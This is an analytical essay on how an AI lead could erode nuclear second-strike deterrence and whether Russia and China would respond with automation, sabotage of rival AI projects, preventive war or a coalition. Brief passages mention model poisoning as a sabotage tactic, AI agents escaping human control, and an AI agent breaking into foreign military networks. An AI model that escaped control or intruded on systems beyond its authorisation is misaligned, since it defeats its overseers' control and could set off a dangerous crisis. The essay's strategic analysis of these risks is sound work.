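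His evidence on spending doesn't obviously support even a tenfold cut. It comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now.

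Pimpale replies that most of the price of parts also pays for thinking. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing. Defense firms also spend heavily on paperwork and on staff with security clearances. These points make a large saving plausible, but physical tests take time and use up hardware, and a state that wants tens of thousands of interceptors still has to build and launch them.

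Pimpale also compares the attacker's costs mainly with the price of new silos, submarines and missiles, but a weaker state's cheapest options are netting and fake trucks, which it can make without advanced AI. So his argument is more convincing for missile defense than for hunting launchers.

### How large the AI lead is

Pimpale's scenario also requires one state to be far ahead in AI for years. Current leads appear much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also estimates that models anyone can download trail the leading closed models by months. Russia is probably further behind than China, since no Russian company is close to the frontier.

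A seven-month lead gives the United States little advantage if costs fall steadily. Suppose AI cuts the cost of military hardware tenfold over nine years, and China gets each improvement seven months after the United States. China would then pay about 16 percent more than the United States at any given time, which is far too small a difference to reverse a ratio of ten to one.

Such estimates, however, cover only models that researchers can test, so they leave out secret military systems and unreleased commercial models. Two states with equally good models may also have very different numbers of computer chips, and the one with more chips can run more AI engineers. A state with the better model could still lack the factories or satellites to make use of it. China builds more ships and electronics than the United States, which would offset some of an American lead in software.

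A few months could also matter much more in what researchers call a fast takeoff, in which AI begins to improve itself and goes from below human ability to far above it within months. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces new military advantages faster than rivals can adapt to them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that strategic weapons generally take a very long time to modify, so accelerated science might advance faster than they can be updated. It also suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but would risk a destabilizing arms race.

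The attacker would also face delays, because it would have to build and test equipment and persuade cautious officers and politicians to rely on it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case as long as progress is gradual and leads stay short, though they accept that a fast takeoff could change their answer. A short lead is most likely to matter for attacks that need only new software, such as analyzing existing satellite pictures or breaking into networks.

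### Real and feared vulnerability

AI may make a state fear for its nuclear arsenal even when the arsenal is safe. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking rivals' nuclear forces can destabilize a nuclear balance if those rivals merely believe it works, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works fully. They wrote in 2018 that Russia and China appeared to think the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that such fears push nuclear powers toward hair-trigger alert.

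Rivals can see a country launch satellites or fill the sea with sensors, but they may not notice when it gets better at analyzing data it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks this could leave their arsenals vulnerable for a time without their knowing it.

Deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks retaliation is, whereas a state's wish for allies depends on what its own leaders believe. AI could change one belief without changing the other. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that their missiles would survive a first strike, they would look for allies even if American leaders still feared retaliation and China didn't need the help. If the United States secretly learned to find nearly all of China's launchers, China would need allies, but its leaders would see no reason to seek them because they would not know their missiles were vulnerable.

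## What a threatened nuclear power could do alone

A government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack was weakening could respond in several ways without an ally. It could build more weapons and hide them better. It could arrange to fire them sooner, or to have them fired even if its leaders were dead. It could sabotage the AI projects it feared, or go to war before those projects gave its rival a decisive advantage. The table lists these responses from least to most dangerous.

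| Response | Main cost | Speed | Accidents it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and better-hidden weapons | Billions of dollars for new missiles, little for decoys | Days to disperse existing weapons, years to build new ones | Crashes and mishaps with weapons on the move |
| Launch on warning, delegated or automatic retaliation | Little money if the sensors exist, but weaker political control | Hours to change orders, years to build sensors | Nuclear war over a false alarm, or an unauthorized launch |
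| Sabotage of the rival's AI | Little money, but a risk of reprisals | Quick once spies have access, but the damage may be temporary | The rival mistakes it for the start of an attack |
| Preventive war | Possibly the attacker's own cities | Immediate | War against a rival that was not a threat |

### More weapons and better hiding places

A state with missile trucks in garrisons and submarines in port can send more of them out within days, but building new weapons takes much longer. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that replacing America's 400 land-based missiles would cost about $141 billion, and it did not expect the first new ones until the 2030s. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*. If a rival's AI improved within months, a threatened state would have to rely mostly on the weapons it already had.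 The paper argues that modifying those weapons probably would not protect them against every weakness AI might find, and that preparing many different ways of striking back would be safer.

A threatened nuclear power might now build uncrewed bombers or submarines, which could stay out far longer than crewed ones. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks such craft could make retaliation more reliable for a country with few weapons. But no one would be on board to notice a mistake and stop it. When the United States was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said "I like the man in the loop" to explain why he wanted a crew for nuclear missions.

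Keeping nuclear weapons on the move has caused accidents even when crews were aboard. In the 1960s, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One collided with a refueling plane over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium, and the United States ended the flights after the second.

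These accidents were serious, but building and hiding weapons is still the safest response, because a mistake is unlikely to start a war. Its main weakness is that extra missiles are useless if one cyberattack can stop launch orders from reaching any of them. A state that feared this would have to change how it orders retaliation.

### Faster or automatic retaliation

A state with good sensors can adopt launch on warning at little extra cost, but it then risks launching in response to a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

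AI might reduce false alarms, and Horowitz notes that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. But nobody has data from real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the AI on simulated ones. Officers might also trust the system too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In one experiment Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one.

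If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and officers catch 99 percent of false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 1 percent a year. If AI halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust the system so much that they check its warnings less carefully and catch only 95 percent of the false ones, the chance rises to 2.5 percent.

Launch on warning doesn't help if the attacker kills the leaders before they can give an order. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib discuss possible responses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. If AI-guided drones made assassination easy, the United States could give more people that authority. President Eisenhower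 did something similar in the late 1950s, when he authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Delegation is quick and cheap, but it means more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to address the same problem. Horowitz notes disagreement about whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this "dead hand" a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It is only a partial precedent if officers still had to act on the order. Perimeter may have made a hasty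 launch less likely, because leaders who expected retaliation to follow their deaths could wait to see whether a warning was real.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a more dangerous system that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends it a coded message. If the message is due daily and each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to arrive for some innocent reason, the chance of an accidental launch within ten years is about 3.6 percent.

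They also suggest that a weak state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, causing a nuclear winter. Missile defenses could not stop this because the weapons would not be launched. But the threat is probably weaker than they suggest, because nuclear winter is expected to come mainly from the smoke of burning cities, and a remote explosion would burn much less. The state would also have to convince its enemies that the stockpile existed without letting them find it.

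Goldstein and Salib are unsure that AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. Their main point is that a state's efforts to prevent AI from disabling its arsenal could be extremely dangerous even if AI could not do so.

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to launch a second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, and he thinks North Korea or Pakistan might be tempted to automate. He also expects autocrats to be more willing to automate than elected leaders, because autocrats trust their soldiers less.

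China's record does not fit this argument well. China kept its warheads in storage while its deterrent was doubtful, and is moving toward launch on warning now that its force is much larger. Wu Riqiang's point about political control fits this record better than a simple link between insecurity and automation. Horowitz says, though, that his prediction holds only if other things are equal, and that there is not yet good evidence to test it.

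The United States, Britain, France and China have said they will not let AI make key decisions about using nuclear weapons. Russia is not among the countries Horowitz lists. He suggests a wider agreement to keep people in control of launches, but he expects the states that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the least willing to sign.

### Threatening the rival's AI projects

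A state could attack the AI that threatens its missiles instead of protecting the missiles themselves. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such attacks could deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. They were concerned with superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals, so those rivals would want to wreck the project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would have much to gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

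MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear deterrent threatens punishment after an attack, while sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop the AI project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage could deter even if nobody knew who was responsible. They think it is feasible because advanced AI needs data centers that are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

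A state could start small. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions cyberattacks, "model poisoning" (corrupting an AI model so that it misbehaves) and, at the extreme, destroying data centers or chip supplies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also lists hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles, and finally exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics across the country.

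Past sabotage has caused only limited delays. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would also come too late if the rival had already copied its best model elsewhere or used the model to improve its sensors and weapons.

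Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line for AI be the point at which AI systems develop their successors without human help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence, and he thinks this automated development might be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months to years, which would leave time for sabotage.

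They add that a vague threat can still work. Nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But states don't routinely shut down each other's power grids, whereas AI companies are always automating a little more of their research. A rival could easily find that no single step seemed worth a confrontation.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the related problem that states may not be able to tell how far a rival has progressed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this makes any AI race dangerous, not just one in which states threaten sabotage. That is true, but bad information does more harm to a strategy that depends on acting at the right moment.

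Researchers at RAND have also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would make a state stop its AI project. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up the project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and might push it toward less risky methods. These effects are a good reason to expect delay, but that is a weaker claim than saying MAIM would prevent a bid for dominance.

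Delaney tries to put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur:

- He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage.
- If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

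Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, but they show that the argument can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it cannot compete in AI.

### When preventive action pays

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explained the general logic of preventive action in a 2014 article on shifts in power. A state has reason to attack when it expects to lose more from a rival's new weapons than from stopping them. If each side can see what the other is doing, this need not lead to war, because the threat of attack persuades the rival not to build the weapons. War becomes likely when the rival might build them in secret. The threatened state may then attack without proof, sometimes against a country that was not building such weapons. Their example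 is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival's AI project will make it lose 60, in invented units. It can wait, sabotage the project or go to war. Sabotage halves the danger, but the state loses 5 directly and runs a 10 percent risk of a war in which it would lose 80. For simplicity, war removes the danger completely in this example.

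| Choice | Direct cost | Expected cost of war | Expected loss from the rival's AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Sabotage | 5 | 8 | 15 | 28 |
| War | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Sabotage prevents an expected loss of 15 and adds one of 13, so it is barely worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the risk of war were above 12.5 percent instead of 10, or if the project's chance of success were 40 percent instead of 50. In the second case, the expected loss would be 24 from waiting and 25 from sabotage. No intelligence agency could estimate either probability that precisely.

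Uncertainty about the rival's progress also raises the state's expected loss. The 50 percent might be an average of two possibilities that seem equally likely: the rival is close to success, with a 90 percent chance, or far away, with a 10 percent chance. If the rival is close, the expected loss is 54 from waiting and 40 from sabotage. If the rival is far away, it is only 6 from waiting and 16 from sabotage. A state that knew which was true would use sabotage only if the rival was close, for an average loss of 23. A state that doesn't know does best to use sabotage in both cases, for an average loss of 28, and half the time it attacks a project that posed little danger.

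A threatened nuclear power could wait for better information, but its chance to act might pass. If the rival protects its data centers in the meantime, so that sabotage removes only a quarter of the danger, the average loss from waiting is 29.75, and acting immediately on poor information is the better choice. Inspections would help both states, because the threatened state would avoid unnecessary risks and its rival would avoid being attacked for no reason.

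The rival could also deliberately make sabotage less effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the example, if resilience meant that sabotage removed only a quarter of the danger, the threatened state's total expected loss from sabotage would rise to 35.5, compared with 30 from waiting. Waiting would then be better, but the state would still face that loss of 30 and would no longer have its least damaging remedy. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see such protection as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which is more promising because it also addresses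 the threatened state's fear.

Reassurance is difficult, however. *Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. Delaney doubts that the United States could make such a promise binding, because nobody could enforce it once the United States was dominant.

### War against a nuclear-armed AI leader

If war would do the attacker 80 units of harm, it makes no sense in the example even if the rival is certain to succeed, because the rival's success would do only 60. War could make sense if leaders rated the loss of their independence at 100 and were 90 percent sure they would lose it. But the attacker would also have to believe that it could destroy the AI project and survive the war. War against a rival with a secure second strike would probably do the attacker far more than 80 units of harm.

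States have carried out preventive attacks on nuclear programs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's program, but that campaign is weak evidence of how an attack on American or Chinese data centers would end.

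*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the paper points out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Leaders might take a similar risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan would be particularly dangerous because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

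A country with little AI of its own could be the most likely to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state like Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' AI. It would have to start that war while its nuclear weapons still deterred retaliation. At that point it would still be fairly safe, so most leaders would probably wait.

### The Soviet reaction to "Star Wars"

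The Soviet Union had a similar fear in the 1980s. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles useless. His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars." Within days, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said the United States was trying to take away his country's ability to retaliate.

Soviet leaders responded first with diplomacy. In August 1983, Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space. Mikhail Gorbachev later tried to confine the American program to the laboratory, and his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986 failed over this issue.

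The Soviet Union also looked for weapons that could defeat the planned American missile defense. Soviet scientists argued that decoys, extra warheads and attacks on satellites would be much cheaper than building a matching defense. Moscow still approved large research programs in 1985, and in 1987 it launched a prototype laser weapon platform that failed to reach orbit. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents from the period, concluded that the Soviet Union quickly found ways to avoid a direct technological race and concentrated on missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

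There is less evidence that Reagan's program led to riskier launch policies. Perimeter entered service in 1985, but work on it had begun in the 1970s. In 1981, two years before Reagan's speech, the KGB had started a worldwide search for signs of an American first strike. The short flight time of the American missiles due in West Germany in late 1983 was also a more immediate reason to speed up or automate retaliation than a defense that did not yet exist.

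The Soviet response is good evidence that a nuclear power would try diplomacy and new weapons long before it considered preventive war. But the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, and its scientists could see that the American defense was many years away. If AI threatened a country that had a few hundred warheads, and its leaders thought they had only months to respond, they would have no time to build new missiles. Sabotage and changes to launch orders would be among the few responses quick enough to help.

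## Whether threatened nuclear powers would form a coalition

Even if a secure second strike removed Russia's and China's need for allies, they would not necessarily seek allies if they lost it. A state that can no longer count on retaliation might protect itself in some other way, and an ally helps only if it can supply what the state has lost. Before 1945 an ally usually could, because two armies are stronger than one, but an extra army cannot hide a submarine or stop a nuclear warhead.

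### What an ally's arsenal would add

Return to the example in which D is 100 and G is 10, and suppose a rival's AI superiority has cut a state's chance of retaliating, R, to 0.05. The state no longer deters an attack, because the attacker expects to lose only 5. Now an ally promises to retaliate too, and the attacker sees a 10 percent chance that it would succeed, whatever happens to the first state's missiles. The chance that at least one of them retaliates is

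1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145

The expected loss rises to 14.5, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. The ally has restored deterrence, though it would have been nearly worthless to a state with an R of 0.9.

This result assumes that the two states' chances of retaliating are independent, but the same AI lead could disarm both. Software that finds Chinese missile trucks can probably be trained to find Russian ones. The ally would then be unable to retaliate in the cases where the first state needs its help, and the ally's overall chance of retaliating may also have fallen.

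| Situation | Chance that at least one retaliates | Attacker's expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ally | 0.05 | 5 | No |
| Ally with a chance of 0.10, independent | 0.145 | 14.5 | Yes |
| Ally with a chance of 0.10, overlapping as much as possible | 0.10 | 10 | Breaks even |
| Ally also reduced to 0.05, independent | 0.0975 | 9.75 | No, narrowly |
| Ally also reduced to 0.05, for the same reason | 0.05 | 5 | No |

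In the last row, the ally adds nothing. A partner is therefore most valuable if its arsenal has different weaknesses from one's own. Russia and China have separate command systems, so a cyberattack designed for one would probably not work on the other. If they linked those systems to coordinate better, they might create a shared weakness.

An attacker could also strike one state and leave its ally alone. The ally's missiles would then be intact, and the attacker would have to guess whether the ally's leaders would fire them on the other state's behalf. If those missiles had a 90 percent chance of getting through, even a 6 percent chance that the leaders would fire them would be enough to restore deterrence in this example, so an unreliable ally is still useful if its arsenal is safe.

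However, a safe partner has little reason to make the promise. If its own R is 0.9, help from a state with an R of 0.05 raises it only to 0.905, and the promise could drag it into a nuclear war. Two states need each other most when both have weak deterrents but neither deterrent is negligible. If their chances are equal and independent, each state can no longer deter alone once its R drops below 0.1, and the two can no longer deter together once each state's R drops below about 0.051. If the leader's AI halved both chances every six months, an alliance would extend deterrence by slightly less than six months.

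A more cautious attacker would move both ends of this range, but an ally's arsenal would still matter only between safety and helplessness.

An ally's conventional forces could also help by making the victim harder to conquer. At an R of 0.05, cutting G from 10 to 4 would restore deterrence. But an attacker that had just disarmed the victim could threaten the victim's armies and cities with nuclear weapons, so conventional help would probably be less useful than it was before 1945.

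### What partners could supply besides retaliation

An ally could do more good by helping a state's own missiles survive. Russia and China could start by cooperating on early warning, because each can see missiles that the other would detect late. Missiles fired at China from the northern United States would cross the Arctic and Siberia, where Russian radars would detect them first. China-US Focus' *China, Russia and Missile Diplomacy* points out that radars in China and shared satellites could also give Russia more warning of launches in Asia.

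A second set of sensors would also guard against false alarms. If each country's system wrongly reported an attack once a year, for ten minutes at a random moment, and the errors were independent, the false alarms would coincide about once in 26,000 years. But to get this benefit, Chinese leaders would have to wait for Russia to confirm an attack before firing, which would mean trusting a foreign government with their survival.

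Russia could also offer China's missile submarines safer waters in the Sea of Okhotsk, which is enclosed, well defended and only about 6,000 kilometers from Seattle. Neither government has announced such an arrangement, and putting both fleets in one sea would let an attacker concentrate its search there. Russia could avoid that problem by instead helping China make its submarines quieter. *A Marriage of Convenience?* (Maggard 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, includes submarines among the fields in which the two countries share designs.

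A coalition of Russia and China would be better at protecting missiles than at catching up with the United States in AI. The two countries could combine their chips and data, unlike their nuclear arsenals, but Russia has few advanced chips to contribute. It can give China engineering knowledge from the Soviet period and data from the war in Ukraine. The countries that could help China most are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make the most advanced chips or the machines and materials for producing them. All four depend on the United States for protection.

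### Russian and Chinese cooperation so far

On October 3, 2019, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. RFE/RL quoted him as saying it would "radically enhance China's defense capability", although his spokesman would not say when it would be ready. Dahlgren (2019) noted in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* that the details were unknown at the time. Carnegie Moscow Center's *What are the implications of the early warning missile system* concluded that Russia would help with radars, satellites and data centers rather than sell a complete system. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow arms control researcher, thought Russia was probably providing advice, but that the two countries might later exchange warning data.

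By American estimates, Chinese satellites can now detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert can reach a command center within three or four minutes. It is unclear how much of this capability China owes to Russia. Russia's help improved China's own ability to retaliate, but it did not include a promise to retaliate on China's behalf.

The two countries have also worked together on missile defense. Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025) reports exercises in December 2025, a month after talks on missile defense and strategic stability. In 2019, Stefanovich had expected a third round soon. If both sources are counting the same series, the governments did not treat the third round as urgent.

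Russia and China may be secretly working on a bigger project. The Insider's *Shooting Starlink*, an investigation with Der Spiegel and Le Monde, describes a leaked protocol that officials from the two countries signed in Moscow in June 2023. They planned a system to intercept medium-range and hypersonic missiles near the end of their flight. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thought it would probably enter service around 2030. The documents end in 2023, but the journalists infer from officials' later flights between the two countries that the work continued. Such a system would probably do little against long-range American missiles, which arrive faster, but it could protect command posts and missile bases from conventional weapons stationed nearby.

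In May 2025, Putin and Xi Jinping accused unnamed nuclear powers of preparing to strike first and then use missile defenses against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). They also condemned Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and called for further cooperation on military uses of AI. They promised to coordinate their policies but not to defend each other. A year later, according to *Putin and Xi Say Trump’s Plan for ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense System* (2026), they called the shield "a clear threat to strategic stability" and criticized the United States for the end of New START.

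Joint military patrols are more visible but matter less for retaliation. On December 9, 2025, two Russian and two Chinese bombers flew together over the Pacific. IDSA's *China Military Digest December 2025* (2025) counts one or two such flights a year since 2019. Bombers are slow and sit on known airfields, so these flights would hardly worry an attacker planning a disarming strike. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also lists naval exercises and Pacific patrols in 2026.

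Putin has called this "an allied relationship". The Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019) says Russia cooperates because doing so barely reduces its security, earns it money and creates difficulties for the United States. Two governments that still trusted their nuclear arsenals could easily cooperate this much. So the record shows that Russia and China recognize a common danger, but not that either has begun to feel helpless.

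### Obstacles to a coalition

Russia and China disagree about what is worth fighting for. Stefanovich said in 2019 that Russia had no interest in joining China's disputes in the South China Sea or with India, and that China did not want its policy in Central and Eastern Europe associated with Russia. They could avoid much of this disagreement by promising help only if someone attacked the other's nuclear forces, so Russia would not have to fight for Taiwan. But some Chinese missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States might bomb them in a war over Taiwan without intending to disarm China. Russia would then have to decide within hours whether its promise applied.

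Both governments would also have to notice the danger in time. If each independently has a 50% chance of discovering that American AI can find its missiles, there is only a 25% chance that both will. If only one found out, it could warn the other, but it might have to reveal how it spied on the United States, and the other government might suspect that the warning was a trick to win its support.

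Even if Russia and China both saw the danger, each might leave the other to deal with it. Suppose that slowing the American AI program would take resources worth 6 units and spare each country a loss of 5. The effort would be worthwhile for the two together, but neither would undertake it alone. Free riding is less of a problem with early warning or submarine design, because the supplier can withhold help from a partner that gives nothing in return.

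A partner can also become a threat. If Russia helped China match American AI, China might learn to find Russia's missile trucks in Siberia, and Russia would have no way to catch up. Sharing warning data also reveals what a country's radars can and cannot detect. Pavel Luzin, an expert quoted by The Insider, calls missile defense technology "the holy of holies", which Moscow had never wanted to share. Moscow's apparent willingness to share it now suggests that Russian leaders fear China less than they did, or need it more. Maggard finds that China, too, seems to have limited cooperation on advanced weapons when it did not serve Chinese technological ambitions.

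The United States could also try to divide Russia and China. If each would lose 10 alone and 4 in a coalition, Washington could break up the coalition by offering one of them terms under which it would lose only 3. The other would then lose 10, so each would have reason to settle first. Maggard recommends that the United States deal with Beijing and Moscow separately to create friction between them. He thinks China needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia.

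In its *Adversary Entente Task Force Update, July 9, 2025* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War considers it infeasible to split Russia from China. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had reportedly told the European Union's top diplomat that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine because the United States would then focus on China. Walker, Matura and colleagues (2026), in *The China-Russia Meta-Threat*, find that the partnership is growing despite friction and the inequality between the two countries. This is good evidence that Russia would be hard to win over while the war lasts, but weaker evidence about AI, where China is the country Washington has most reason to bargain with.

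### Settling with the leader

Instead of resisting, a threatened state could accept the leader's terms. In the third stage of Fiammenghi's account, states side with a power they can no longer defeat. Suppose that settling early costs 30, maintaining a coalition costs 5, and a state whose coalition fails has to accept harsher terms that cost 60. If p is the chance that the coalition succeeds, it is the better choice when

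5 + 60 × (1 − p) < 30

which requires p to be above about 58 percent. If the leader offered milder terms that cost only 10, the coalition would need a 92 percent chance of success. The benign-intent explanation would therefore still matter after nuclear deterrence had failed, because a leader that asked for little would give others less reason to combine.

Germany and Japan have prospered under American protection, but their governments did not fear that Washington wanted to replace them. Chinese and Russian leaders do, so they would probably expect to lose much more by settling with the United States. To settle, they would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promises once nobody could force it to.

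A threatened state would give up less under negotiated limits, since it could keep both its independence and its second strike. The ABM Treaty worked partly because each side could count the other's interceptors. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to count if a rival used an AI model to search satellite pictures. Governments could more easily limit the weapons an attacker would need alongside such a model, such as interceptors in orbit or missiles stationed close to a rival's launchers. They could also promise not to enter each other's nuclear command networks, though only spies could check whether they kept that promise.

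The leader might accept limits to avoid sabotage or a hasty launch by a frightened rival. It would have the most reason to do so while its advantage was small, because its rivals would have little left to bargain with once it was confident it could disarm them.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

In late September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", and the White House said the new Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share.

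The United States and China both described their AI talks as a way to manage shared dangers. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. None of these subjects concerns an American attack on Chinese missiles.

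The incident channel could still reduce the nuclear risk from accidents involving AI. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to use it when an AI agent breaks into foreign systems or an accidental cyberattack does serious harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. If an American agent entered a Chinese military network by accident, a prompt explanation might stop China from treating it as the start of an attack. But China would have to believe the explanation, and a real attacker could give the same one.

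In November, Bessent said the two governments had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a formal round of talks by the end of the month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Even a written promise would barely reduce the danger to China's arsenal, because a human president could order a first strike that AI had planned. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Rediff's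 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the United States will continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

So far the dialogue is much too narrow to replace either a secure second strike or a coalition. Russia is not part of it, so it could become a separate deal that divides Russia and China, but there is no sign of that yet. In October, Moscow and Beijing again promised to support each other firmly on their fundamental interests, according to the Greek defense site Onalert.

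Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted in VOA's article on the incident channel, thinks cooperation between China and the United States is difficult because China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. That belief also helps explain why China has not sought an alliance against American AI, since a government that expects to catch up on its own has less need of allies.

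### When a coalition would form in time

Russia and China would be most likely to form a coalition against a threat that grew over several years, that both could see, and that endangered both of their arsenals without making either country helpless. A missile shield with thousands of interceptors in orbit fits this description better than an AI system on a secret network. Both countries could watch the launches, and their combined warheads would strain the shield more than either country's alone. Golden Dome has already prompted joint statements from the two countries, although it is far from complete. If the United States also refused to limit the shield and offered neither country a separate deal, they would have few better options than forming a coalition.

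Such a coalition would probably begin with practical measures, since these are useful even if a partner later breaks its word. Early signs would include a permanent exchange of warning data, Chinese missile submarines in Russian waters, and a public promise to treat an attack on either country's nuclear forces as an attack on both. The first two would take months or years to prepare, while the promise could be made quickly.

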